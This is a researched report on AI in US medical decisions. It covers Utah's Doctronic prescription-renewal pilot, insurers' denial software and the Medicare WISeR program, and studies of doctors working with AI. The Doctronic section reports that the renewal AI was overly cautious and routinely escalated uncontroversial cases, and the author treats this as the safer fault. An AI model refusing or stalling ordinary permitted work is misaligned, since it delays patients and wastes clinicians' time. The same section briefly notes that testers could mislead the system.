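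The AI then asks, as a doctor might, why the patient takes the medicine, whether it works, and whether they have had side effects, new illnesses or allergies. It also checks for interactions with other medicines and asks about any blood tests the drug requires. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the renewal can go to the pharmacy. The service costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

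The software must refer a request to a physician if it is complex, contains conflicting information or suggests that the medicine is causing harm, although the agreement doesn't give the thresholds. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can refer a renewal to one of Doctronic's physicians, and the prescription must carry a notice that it came from an AI. Once physicians stop checking every case in advance, the pharmacist becomes the only professional who handles each renewal before the patient takes the medicine. But pharmacists often have little information beyond the dispensing history, which the AI already had.

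The agreement reduces physician review in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends the renewal and a physician reviews it afterwards.
- After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, along with the cases the AI escalates.

The first phase is decision support. In the second, a reviewer can still find every error, but perhaps only after the patient has collected the medicine. In the last, reviewers check only exceptions and a sample of other cases.

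Published accounts disagree about the figure of 250. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes it as 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, and Nonalgorithmic gives a similar account. The signed agreement states in two places that the count is of patients across the whole system. The list of medicines uses at least nine classes, so a count by class would mean at least 2,250 reviews before the AI could send everything on its own. In practice, 250 patients is a minimum and doesn't automatically start the second phase, because the state can amend the plan in writing and has said that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before moving on.

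### What the first nine months showed

The first results covered five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. These physicians worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small.

On 22 October 2026 the public radio station KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project published figures that Doctronic had reported to the state. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Physicians raised safety concerns about 13 of the renewals they reviewed, and in each case both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. Doctronic claims 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events.

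The AI thus completed at most about a quarter of the requests. The 72% in the earlier results probably has a different denominator, since at that rate the same number of requests would have produced nearly 1,700 renewals. Many people may have asked for a medicine that wasn't on the list, failed the photograph check or given up before the AI reached a recommendation. Others would have gone to a physician. The system has so far replaced much less of the work than one would expect from the number of requests.

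It is hard to calculate an error rate from the 13 flagged renewals without knowing how many renewals the physicians reviewed. If all of the reviewed renewals were among the fewer than 600 that the AI completed, the rate is above 2%. The absence of reported harm is also weak evidence of safety with so few cases. When no harm occurs in *n* independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the 95% confidence level, or 0.5% for 600 renewals. Where physicians checked prescriptions before they went out, the lack of harm is also partly due to their review.

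Disagreements will matter more in the second phase. Suppose 1,000 patients each request one renewal and the AI approves 72% of them. If physicians would reject 9% of those approvals, as they did in the first five months, about 65 prescriptions would go out that a physician would have stopped. At a disagreement rate of 3%, about 22 would. Some of these disagreements would be harmless differences of opinion, since doctors also disagree with one another. According to a State of Utah presentation, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed among themselves.

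That comparison is fairer than expecting perfect agreement, but it can't reveal errors that the AI and the reviewers share. If a reviewer sees only the patient's conversation with the AI, and the patient doesn't mention failing kidneys, the AI and the reviewer will probably both approve the renewal. Comparing renewals with later blood tests and hospital visits would be a better check. The state has started an outside evaluation, which relies on ten volunteer clinicians instead of an official auditor, according to Nonalgorithmic.

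Zach Boyd, who heads Utah's AI office, said the system had been overly cautious and often sent uncontroversial cases to doctors (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Such caution wastes physicians' time and delays patients, but it is the safer fault in an early test. However, outside testers found weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead the system.

### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had gone live. On 20 April 2026, it called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The board argues that a refill is a clinical decision, because a doctor who renews a prescription should check whether the dose still suits the patient, whether side effects or interactions have appeared, and whether the medicine still works. Without those checks, a patient might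 stay on the wrong treatment for years.

Blood thinners, for example, become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer or another condition that causes internal bleeding, as the board's chair, Alan Smith, pointed out. Such a patient's prescription was right when a doctor first wrote it, and the dispensing history still looks normal.

A day later, the state declined to suspend the pilot. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce said that a licensed physician still approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before the launch, and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time. It also invited the board to examine the data.

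This was a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but a weaker one to the board's main objection, because the pilot is designed to remove the safeguard the state relied on. The board's position has a problem too, because it describes how a careful doctor renews a prescription, and many real renewals are less careful. A covering doctor may approve a long queue of requests after a brief look at each. The AI should be compared with ordinary practice, but nobody has yet measured both on similar patients.

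### What the AI can't see

Much of the dispute is about access to medical records. Surescripts can show which medicines a patient collected and when, but it doesn't reliably show laboratory results, blood pressure trends, hospital discharge notes or a new diagnosis. Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues wrote in a JAMA Internal Medicine commentary, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." A physician with the full record might see that a patient's kidney function has halved since the last prescription, while the AI has to ask the patient, who may not know.

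In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered three policies in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The strictest would have barred Doctronic's AI from renewing a prescription unless Doctronic could retrieve the patient's health record or the patient agreed to a free video appointment. The loosest would have left the pilot unchanged. The office recommended a middle course, in which Doctronic must encourage patients to share their record or book the appointment. If they refuse, Doctronic would record their reasons and could still renew the prescription.

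One argument for the softer rule is access. By one estimate in the memorandum, 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could exclude some of the people the pilot is meant to help. The office also argued that other services already renew medicines with limited information. Pharmacists in most states, including Utah, can dispense an emergency refill without reaching the prescriber, and telehealth doctors often renew medicines without having seen the patient's earlier records.

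The office conceded that these comparisons are limited. A pharmacist's emergency refill is a stopgap, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient. The pilot covers chronic illness, where changes over time matter most.

The office also argued that mandatory access to records would add little safety because the list already left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is harder to accept, because the signed list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors normally check with blood tests, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug that can affect the kidneys and potassium levels. The same memorandum also proposes that Doctronic have current laboratory values before renewing certain blood thinners, and a recent blood chemistry test before renewing chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. If these drugs need such tests, mandatory access to records could still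 make renewals safer.

Rules for individual drugs would deal with it more directly than a general rule on records. For the blood thinners, the office proposed asking patients about bleeding before each refill, sending the case to a physician if any answer is yes, and adding a physician visit at about day 90. It also proposed dropping flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. The state has since reported removing one drug and strengthening the requirements on health records.

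The argument for access also needs evidence. The memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year in connection with not taking their medicines as prescribed. Faster renewals could prevent some of those deaths, but only among people who stop because they can't get a prescription in time. Others stop because of cost or side effects, or because they forget. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it had no robust evidence of benefit and had scheduled most measurements of it for later phases. The result will depend on what users would otherwise have done. A renewal in minutes clearly helps someone about to run out of blood pressure tablets, but for someone who would have seen a doctor, it may replace the appointment at which the doctor would have noticed a problem.

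In July 2026 the pilot was still in its first phase. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Perrone (2026) reported that the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills. The pilot's original 12-month term ended in October and could be extended once, by up to a year. In mid-November Nonalgorithmic still described the service as open to patients, so the state appears to have let it continue. There is still a separate dispute over who is responsible for a wrong renewal.

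### First prescriptions and proposed licences

Utah has already moved beyond renewals. In October it authorised Nolla Health's AI to write first-time acne prescriptions, with three stages of physician review and prices from $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. For now, doctors must review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). A first prescription is harder than a renewal because the system has to identify the condition and can't rely on an earlier doctor's choice of drug. But a mistaken acne cream will usually do less harm than a mistaken blood thinner, so whether a prescription is new is a poor guide to its risk.

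Other pilots cover physical therapy after childbirth and, through the company Legion Health, some psychiatric medicines. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar, considers most of the medicines in the Doctronic pilot low risk, but she warns in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that approving one use can quickly lead to a much larger role for AI than anyone first intended.

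These pilots rely on temporary waivers. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in the US Congress in January 2025, would create a permanent route. It would allow an AI system to qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe a drug if a state statute authorises it to do so and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the system. Utah's waiver alone would therefore not be enough for Doctronic. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first. Illinois, by contrast, has a 2025 law that bars AI from making therapeutic decisions in mental health care unless a licensed professional reviews and approves them.

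A licence for software would also have to specify which versions it covers, because a developer can replace the model overnight after it has been licensed. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, accepts AI prescribing in principle but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors. For software that changes, that would mean testing each major update as well as the version originally licensed.

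## Insurance coverage for medical care: who may refuse

A patient may go without a treatment their doctor has chosen if the insurer won't pay for it. US insurers decide whether to pay either before the treatment, through prior authorization, or afterwards, when the bill arrives, and they use software in both cases. Many recent laws let software approve a request but require a clinician to make any refusal on medical grounds.

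### From a doctor's request to a refusal

Suppose a doctor wants to treat a patient's back pain with a steroid injection into the spine. The doctor's office sends the insurer a code for the procedure, a code for the diagnosis and notes from the patient's record. Software checks that the patient is insured and that the form is complete. It then compares the request with the insurer's coverage criteria, which might require that the pain has lasted four weeks and that simpler treatments have failed. If the request clearly meets the criteria, the software can approve it at once. Otherwise a nurse usually reviews it, and a physician who works for the insurer decides whether to refuse. The patient or doctor can then appeal.

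Even if a physician signs every refusal, the software may already have determined the outcome. It selects the requests the physician sees, and it may choose which two pages of a long record the physician reads. It can also make predictions, such as a discharge date, that managers expect staff to meet. If the software sends back an incomplete form and the doctor's office never resubmits it, the patient misses the treatment without anyone having made a medical decision.

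### What UnitedHealth's tool predicts

The best-known dispute over such a number concerns Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. The government pays for care directly in traditional Medicare, while private insurers run the alternative, Medicare Advantage. Patients leaving hospital often need weeks of nursing and physical therapy in a skilled nursing facility, and a Medicare Advantage insurer decides when to stop paying for that care.

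UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, used a program called nH Predict, from its subsidiary naviHealth. The families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. According to their complaint in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, summarised in Payerchin's *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, the program draws on records of six million patients. It uses a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function to predict how much care that patient should need.

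A good prediction of length of stay can still be a bad rule for ending payment. If the program predicts 17 days because half of similar patients had gone home by then, an insurer that stopped paying on day 17 would cut off half of such patients too early, even though the forecast was correct for the group.

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the predictions in much this way and overrode patients' own doctors. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. In July the insurer stopped paying for his nursing facility, saying he could safely leave. His family lost several appeals and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. The complaint also alleges a 90% error rate, but that figure is the share of appeals that patients won. Only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, so the figure may not hold for denials that nobody challenged.

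UnitedHealth denies the allegations. A spokesman told Payerchin that the company does not use nH Predict to decide coverage. The company says the tool helps staff tell families and care providers what help a patient may need, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a physician could sign every refusal while the staff who prepare the cases work towards the predicted date. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that naviHealth managers had set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. If so, the prediction could influence a case well before it reached a physician.

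### What the court has decided so far

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two proceed, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith implied in contracts. Both rest on UnitedHealth's plan documents, which stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The plaintiffs therefore have to prove that the company broke its promise about who would decide, not that nH Predict is inaccurate.

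UnitedHealth wanted the court to consider first only whether the tool had replaced physicians in the named patients' cases. The court refused, and on 9 March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered the company to hand over a much wider range of documents. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), it had 21 days to produce material on:

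- how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to supplant physicians' decisions;
- the savings UnitedHealth expected on this kind of care when it bought naviHealth;
- performance reviews, pay and discipline for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about it;
- oversight of the tool by the company's internal AI Review Board, and government investigations of its use.

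The company also had to identify the employees who took part in decisions to end coverage for 300 patients. It had told the court that thousands of employees were involved in such decisions across the proposed class. But it does not have to disclose the tool's source code, data, rules or medical guidelines, because the judge did not consider them relevant to the contract claims. That makes sense in a dispute about who decided, but the case may never show how accurate the tool is.

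The order refers to an October 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled, from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The increase fits the plaintiffs' account but doesn't prove it, partly because insurers relaxed their authorization rules early in the pandemic, which may have made the 2020 figure unusually low. Judge Elkins expressly left open whether nH Predict makes coverage determinations, and no court has found that it does.

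The case is still some way from trial. In May the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until September to submit expert evidence for a class action, which would let them represent other patients. At a hearing on 1 September, Judge Elkins moved that deadline to 14 October and let UnitedHealth amend its defence (*Minute Entry*, 2026). The plaintiffs argue that members paid a "price premium" for plans that did not deliver what they promised (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). UnitedHealth wanted to amend its defence to respond that courts may not second-guess insurance rates filed with a regulator.

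### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

The insurer Cigna used much simpler software, called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), to review bills after treatment. The news organisation ProPublica described it in March 2023. The software compared the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If the two didn't match, the claim went into a batch of proposed denials for a company doctor to sign. ProPublica reported that in two months of 2022 Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

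At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take doctors 100 hours. Five minutes on each would take 25,000 hours. Nobody can open a patient's record in 1.2 seconds, so if that figure is right, the doctors were signing decisions the software had already made.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said PxDx only matches codes, involves no AI, and speeds up payment for common, fairly cheap procedures. It also said the system could not deny anyone care because the patients had already been treated. That is a real difference from nH Predict, since refusing a bill doesn't send anyone home from a nursing facility. But the patient may have to pay the bill, and may avoid the same test next time. The absence of AI matters less, because a doctor's signature adds little if the check needs no medical judgement, and 1.2 seconds is too short if it does.

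### Software may approve, but only a clinician may refuse

Since these disputes began, US regulators and state legislatures have adopted versions of a rule that allows software to help with or approve any request but requires a qualified person to make or review any refusal on medical grounds.

| Rule | What software may not do | What a clinician must do |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rules, in force since 2024 | Decide from group data without regard to the individual patient | Review a medical refusal before the insurer issues it, with expertise in the relevant field |
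| California's SB 1120, since January 2025 | Deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity | Make the decision, taking account of the patient's history and the treating doctor's recommendation |
| Texas's SB 815, since September 2025 | Make a refusal "wholly or partly" | Make the refusal |
| Arizona's HB 2175, since July 2026 | Serve as the sole basis for a refusal | Review each refusal individually and use independent medical judgement |

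The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, sets the Medicare Advantage rules. In February 2024 CMS explained how those rules apply to a tool like nH Predict. An insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will need care, but it may not end payment on the prediction alone and must first look at the patient's current condition. Later that year CMS proposed further rules specifically for AI but did not adopt them.

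California's law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer can't escape it by arguing, as Cigna did, that its system is too simple to be AI. The Texas wording is stricter and harder to apply. If a physician reads a software recommendation to refuse and agrees with it, the software has arguably "partly" made the refusal, yet the law still lets insurers use software for administration. Arizona's law comes closest to addressing the problem at Cigna, because it regulates both who signs a refusal and how the medical director reviews the case.

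These state laws don't protect everyone in the state. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, and most insured US workers belong to such plans. The rules may also change because Congress is considering its own AI legislation, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026).

### What the rule leaves open

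Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests, of which 900 meet its criteria. The software approves 800, including 30 that it should not have, and sends the other 200 to a physician as proposed refusals. Of those 200, 130 meet the criteria. A physician who reads each file carefully will approve the 130, but one who signs every proposed refusal will leave about one in seven of the patients who qualified without cover. The insurer can claim in both cases that a physician made every refusal, so establishing whether reviewers check what they sign requires evidence beyond the signature.

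The 30 wrongful approvals go through either way, because the rule doesn't require anyone to look at them. Refusals are treated differently for good reason, since a wrongful one can harm a patient's health. Wrongful approvals first cost the insurer money, so insurers already have a strong incentive to look for them. But the money eventually comes from premiums or taxes, and unnecessary procedures can injure people. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, which doctors use to cover chronic wounds, rose from about $250 million in 2019 to over $10 billion in 2024. CMS suspects that much of this was waste or fraud.

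The rule also covers only refusals on medical grounds, so insurers can still reject requests because of a missing code or a wrong form. A slow answer can do as much harm as a refusal. California's law forbids software to delay care on medical grounds, but usually no single person or program is responsible for a backlog.

### How Medicare's WISeR program works

The US government began its own large test of the rule in January 2026. Traditional Medicare had rarely required prior authorization, but under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, six technology companies now review requests for certain services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. These services include spinal steroid injections, implanted nerve stimulators and, in some areas, skin substitutes. The program is due to run through 2031.

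Doctors can ask for approval first or treat the patient and send the bill. If they don't ask first, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays, and the doctors have 45 days to supply records. Companies normally have three days to answer a request for approval, or two if delay could endanger the patient, according to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026). If a company refuses approval and the doctor treats the patient anyway, Medicare automatically denies the claim, although the doctor and patient can appeal. The regional contractors that pay Medicare's bills follow the company's decision, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal opinion from GAO, Congress's audit office.

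CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* states that a licensed clinician will review every refusal. The guide is less clear, because it requires a clinician to confirm that a request fails Medicare's criteria but separately allows refusals for "technical errors" without repeating that requirement. Companies can also dismiss a request that has missing or invalid information, and a dismissal involves no medical review.

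CMS lets doctors stop requesting approval for at least a year if they have submitted at least ten requests and had at least 90% of them approved. Companies may set a lower threshold, and Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* (2026) gives 80% for Washington state. Companies can still check up to ten of an exempt doctor's claims a year, which provides some of the protection against wrongful approval that the general rule lacks.

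### Why the companies' pay is controversial

A WISeR company earns money only when it refuses a request. To calculate the payment, CMS starts with the average amount Medicare spends on the service in that area and subtracts a percentage for claims that contractors would have denied anyway. The company receives 25% of the rest, adjusted for quality.

For a $4,000 service with a past denial rate of 10%, that comes to

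$4,000 × 0.90 × 0.25 = $900.

The worst quality score reduces this by 10%, to $810. Critics such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records about WISeR, argue that this reduction is too small to offset the incentive to refuse.

CMS replies that companies lose the payment if the doctor resubmits successfully or wins an appeal. Doctors can resubmit as often as they like and ask to speak to a clinician, and the company has to cover the cost of each new review. This does discourage careless refusals, but how much depends on how many doctors persist. Suppose a company wrongly refuses the $4,000 service and a second review costs it $50. If a share q of doctors' offices give up, the company gains on average

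900 × q − 50 × (1 − q),

which is positive once q exceeds about 5%. Wrongful refusals would therefore be profitable if more than one office in 19 gave up. That calculation leaves out CMS's audits and its power to withhold payment or expel a company, so the safeguard depends heavily on CMS using them. It also doesn't show that any company refuses requests for money.

### The first year's results

In Texas, the companies' clinicians seem to have prevented many refusals. About 62% of requests there were approved at first, and physician review of the rest brought the total to 84%, according to Washington Post figures in the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). If both figures cover the same requests, physicians approved 22 of every 38 that had failed the first step, which cut refusals by more than half. The final rate is still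 below the 90% or more common in Medicare Advantage, but CMS chose these services because it suspected overuse, so even accurate reviews would be expected to approve a smaller share.

Results elsewhere look worse. Records EFF obtained show that two companies refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. On 17 March CMS wrote to Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions". These numbers don't show how many refusals were wrong. In a June letter published by the Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene (2026), members of Congress were still asking CMS for each state's approvals, refusals, dismissals and appeals.

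Delays are better documented. CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey company, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, and found that Zyter had sent no decision letters in Arizona, Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. One request went unanswered for 83 days, according to EFF. In an April survey, sixteen hospitals in Washington state said that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. The companies mostly blamed a rushed start. Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes, while Zyter said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review.

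Doctors in Ohio also reported waits of weeks, according to EFF. Yet about a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company handling requests there, had warned CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. The rule on refusals would have allowed this, because no clinician has to check an approval. Patients would have faced no medical refusals, but the program would not have reduced waste.

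Most of these failures involved portals, letters and backlogs, so they are weak evidence of how well the companies' AI judges requests. Outsiders don't know what data the systems were trained on or how often they are wrong. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) describes more than 800 further pages of records that EFF released in October. EFF is still pressing CMS for more.

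Supporters and critics also disagree about whether Medicare should require prior authorization at all. Federal officials argue that it reduces fraud and contains costs, while *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients found the trial "horrendous" and full of red tape. The officials' argument about cost is reasonable, since traditional Medicare pays for each service and so rewards doctors for ordering more. But prior authorization would delay patients even if nurses did all the reviews. To show that AI improves the process, CMS would have to compare the companies' speed and errors with those of human reviewers handling similar requests.

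CMS has postponed two of the planned services, including deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. In May, GAO concluded that the agency should have submitted the program to Congress before starting it. A House committee approved a ban on funding in June, and the Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up a repeal. Congress left the funding ban out of the temporary spending law that now keeps the program running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, so opponents will have another chance to attach a ban to the next spending bill.

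## How accurate people and models are, alone and together

A physician or loan officer who can overrule a model improves accuracy only by correcting more errors than they introduce. Psychologists compared people with statistical rules on such tasks decades before current AI.

### Experts against simple rules

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, for example on which prisoners would break parole. The formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. By 1989, when Dawes, Faust and Meehl published *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, researchers had made nearly 100 such comparisons, with the same result in almost every one. In one, 29 judges used the personality questionnaires of 861 psychiatric patients to tell psychosis from neurosis. The judges were right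 62% of the time on average, and the best of them was right 67% of the time. A rule that added three of the questionnaire's scores and subtracted two others was right 70% of the time.

Rules gain much of this advantage from consistency. A formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, while a tired expert may not.

Meehl also described when a person should overrule a formula. If a man goes to the cinema every week, a formula will predict that he'll go this week too, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. However, people make such exceptions too often. Dawes and colleagues concluded that experts who are free to depart from a formula overturn more correct predictions than wrong ones. The lending experiments fit this pattern, since staff helped only where they probably knew something the model didn't.

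### Why a pair can beat the person and lose to the model

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest review of people working with AI, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare unlike tasks, the review divided each difference in performance by the spread of the results. On this scale, 0.2 is conventionally a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, people or AI.

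Both results can hold at once. If the person sees the AI's answer and then decides, the pair's accuracy is

A − S + C,

where A is the AI's accuracy alone, S is the share of cases in which the person replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and C is the share in which the person corrects a wrong one. The pair beats the AI only if C is larger than S. It can beat the person even when C is smaller, provided the AI is good enough.

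Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, which used the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI. The last column adds a rough ceiling, which is how often the person, the AI or both would be right if their errors were unrelated.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
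| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

With the birds, participants corrected 17 more of the AI's answers per hundred than they made wrong. With the hotel reviews, they made four more wrong than they corrected, although always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's could have raised accuracy well above the AI's. The review attributes the difference to people who are good at a task also knowing better when to trust themselves. Across the experiments, too, the pair beat both the person and the AI by 0.46 where people were better alone, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better alone.

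The type of task mattered too. Pairs lost 0.27 when they chose from a fixed set of options, such as approving or refusing a loan, but gained 0.19 when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is unlikely to be due to chance. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

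Most of these AI systems were much weaker than current models. The review also chose the better of the two, person or AI, in each experiment after seeing the scores, whereas a hospital has to choose in advance. Choosing afterward slightly overstates the winner's accuracy when an experiment is small. Still, better models make the AI the more accurate of the two more often, and adding a person reduced accuracy in experiments where the AI was more accurate. In more than 95% of the systems, the person had the final say over the AI's answer. Only three experiments assigned some parts of the work to the AI and others to people beforehand. Their average result was positive, but three are too few to rely on.

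### Physicians with GPT-4

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half, chosen at random, could use GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, as well as their usual reference sources. Graders gave points for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps.

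The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. They gained almost nothing from using GPT-4, even though it scored about 16 percentage points higher on its own than the physicians without it. Part of the reason may be that the physicians had no training in using GPT-4, whereas the researchers wrote its instructions carefully when they tested it alone.

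A second trial by Goh and colleagues, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), had a better result. In it, 92 physicians answered questions about what to do for a patient, such as whether to start a treatment or order another test. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about as well as GPT-4 alone. These questions often have several defensible answers, so a physician could use the model to notice a forgotten option without giving up a diagnosis.

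### Microsoft's diagnostic system

The most striking recent result comes from Microsoft's study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, published in *Science* in October 2026. The study compared doctors with AI but did not test them working together. An earlier version, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), explains the set-up. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to commit to a diagnosis.

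A separate language model, the "Gatekeeper", has access to the full case and reveals a finding only when the doctor or AI requests it. For tests the published case doesn't mention, the Gatekeeper generates a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Physicians checked 508 of its replies and flagged eight as possibly inappropriate. Another model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, which allows for small errors that would leave the patient's treatment largely unchanged.

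MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. One ranks the likely diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests and one checks the others' work. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese account of the *Science* study, describes a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, bruising and bleeding gums. OpenAI's GPT-5 on its own investigated nerve disease and never found the cause. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with the patient's stomach surgery and lack of fruit, tested for vitamin C and diagnosed scurvy.

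According to 字母榜, the system was right in about 83% of the 304 cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could look things up and 22% for those who couldn't. On 325 emergency department cases, it scored about 80%, compared with 47%.

The 2025 version of the study reported a score of only 20% for 21 generalists, and *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) objected that these physicians had neither textbooks nor colleagues to consult. The 2026 study answers part of this objection. Access to reference material raised physicians' scores from 22% to 36%, which closed less than a quarter of the gap with the system. The lack of colleagues remains a problem. Hospitals usually send such cases to specialists or teams, and the study included neither, as IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out. The result therefore shows that the system beats a generalist working alone on cases that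 a generalist would normally refer.

The emergency cases are more relevant to ordinary care, but the size of AI's lead over physicians depends on the test. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes another study from 2026, in which an OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct emergency diagnosis in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians, a lead of 12 points rather than 33.

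Most of MAI-DxO's advantage comes from the model inside it. GPT-5 without the five roles scored 78.9% on the difficult cases, so the roles added only about four points. They had a larger effect on cost, cutting the estimated bill for tests and visits from $8,409 a case to $5,430. The physicians with reference material still spent less, at $4,725. A version of MAI-DxO with a budget spent $2,241 a case, less than half as much as the version without one, and was right in 80.9% of cases, about two points lower.

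### From a right diagnosis to a better outcome

Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, criticised older tests for giving a model all the facts at once. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," he told Reuters in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). MAI-DxO has to ask for the facts, but the Gatekeeper answers in clear clinical language. A real patient may forget a symptom, lie about drinking or get worse while waiting for a scan. All 304 patients in the test had illnesses notable enough to publish, so it can't show how often the system would send a healthy person for a biopsy.

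A correct diagnosis is only part of a decision. A doctor may correctly diagnose a slow-growing prostate cancer in a man of 88 and harm him by operating. Doctors also have to list the possible diagnoses at the start of a case and decide which dangerous ones to rule out first. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* describes a study in which every model failed on more than 80% of these early lists, but on fewer than 40% of final diagnoses. A patient with chest pain could be harmed if the list omits a blocked lung artery, even if the model would have reached the right diagnosis once it had all the test results.

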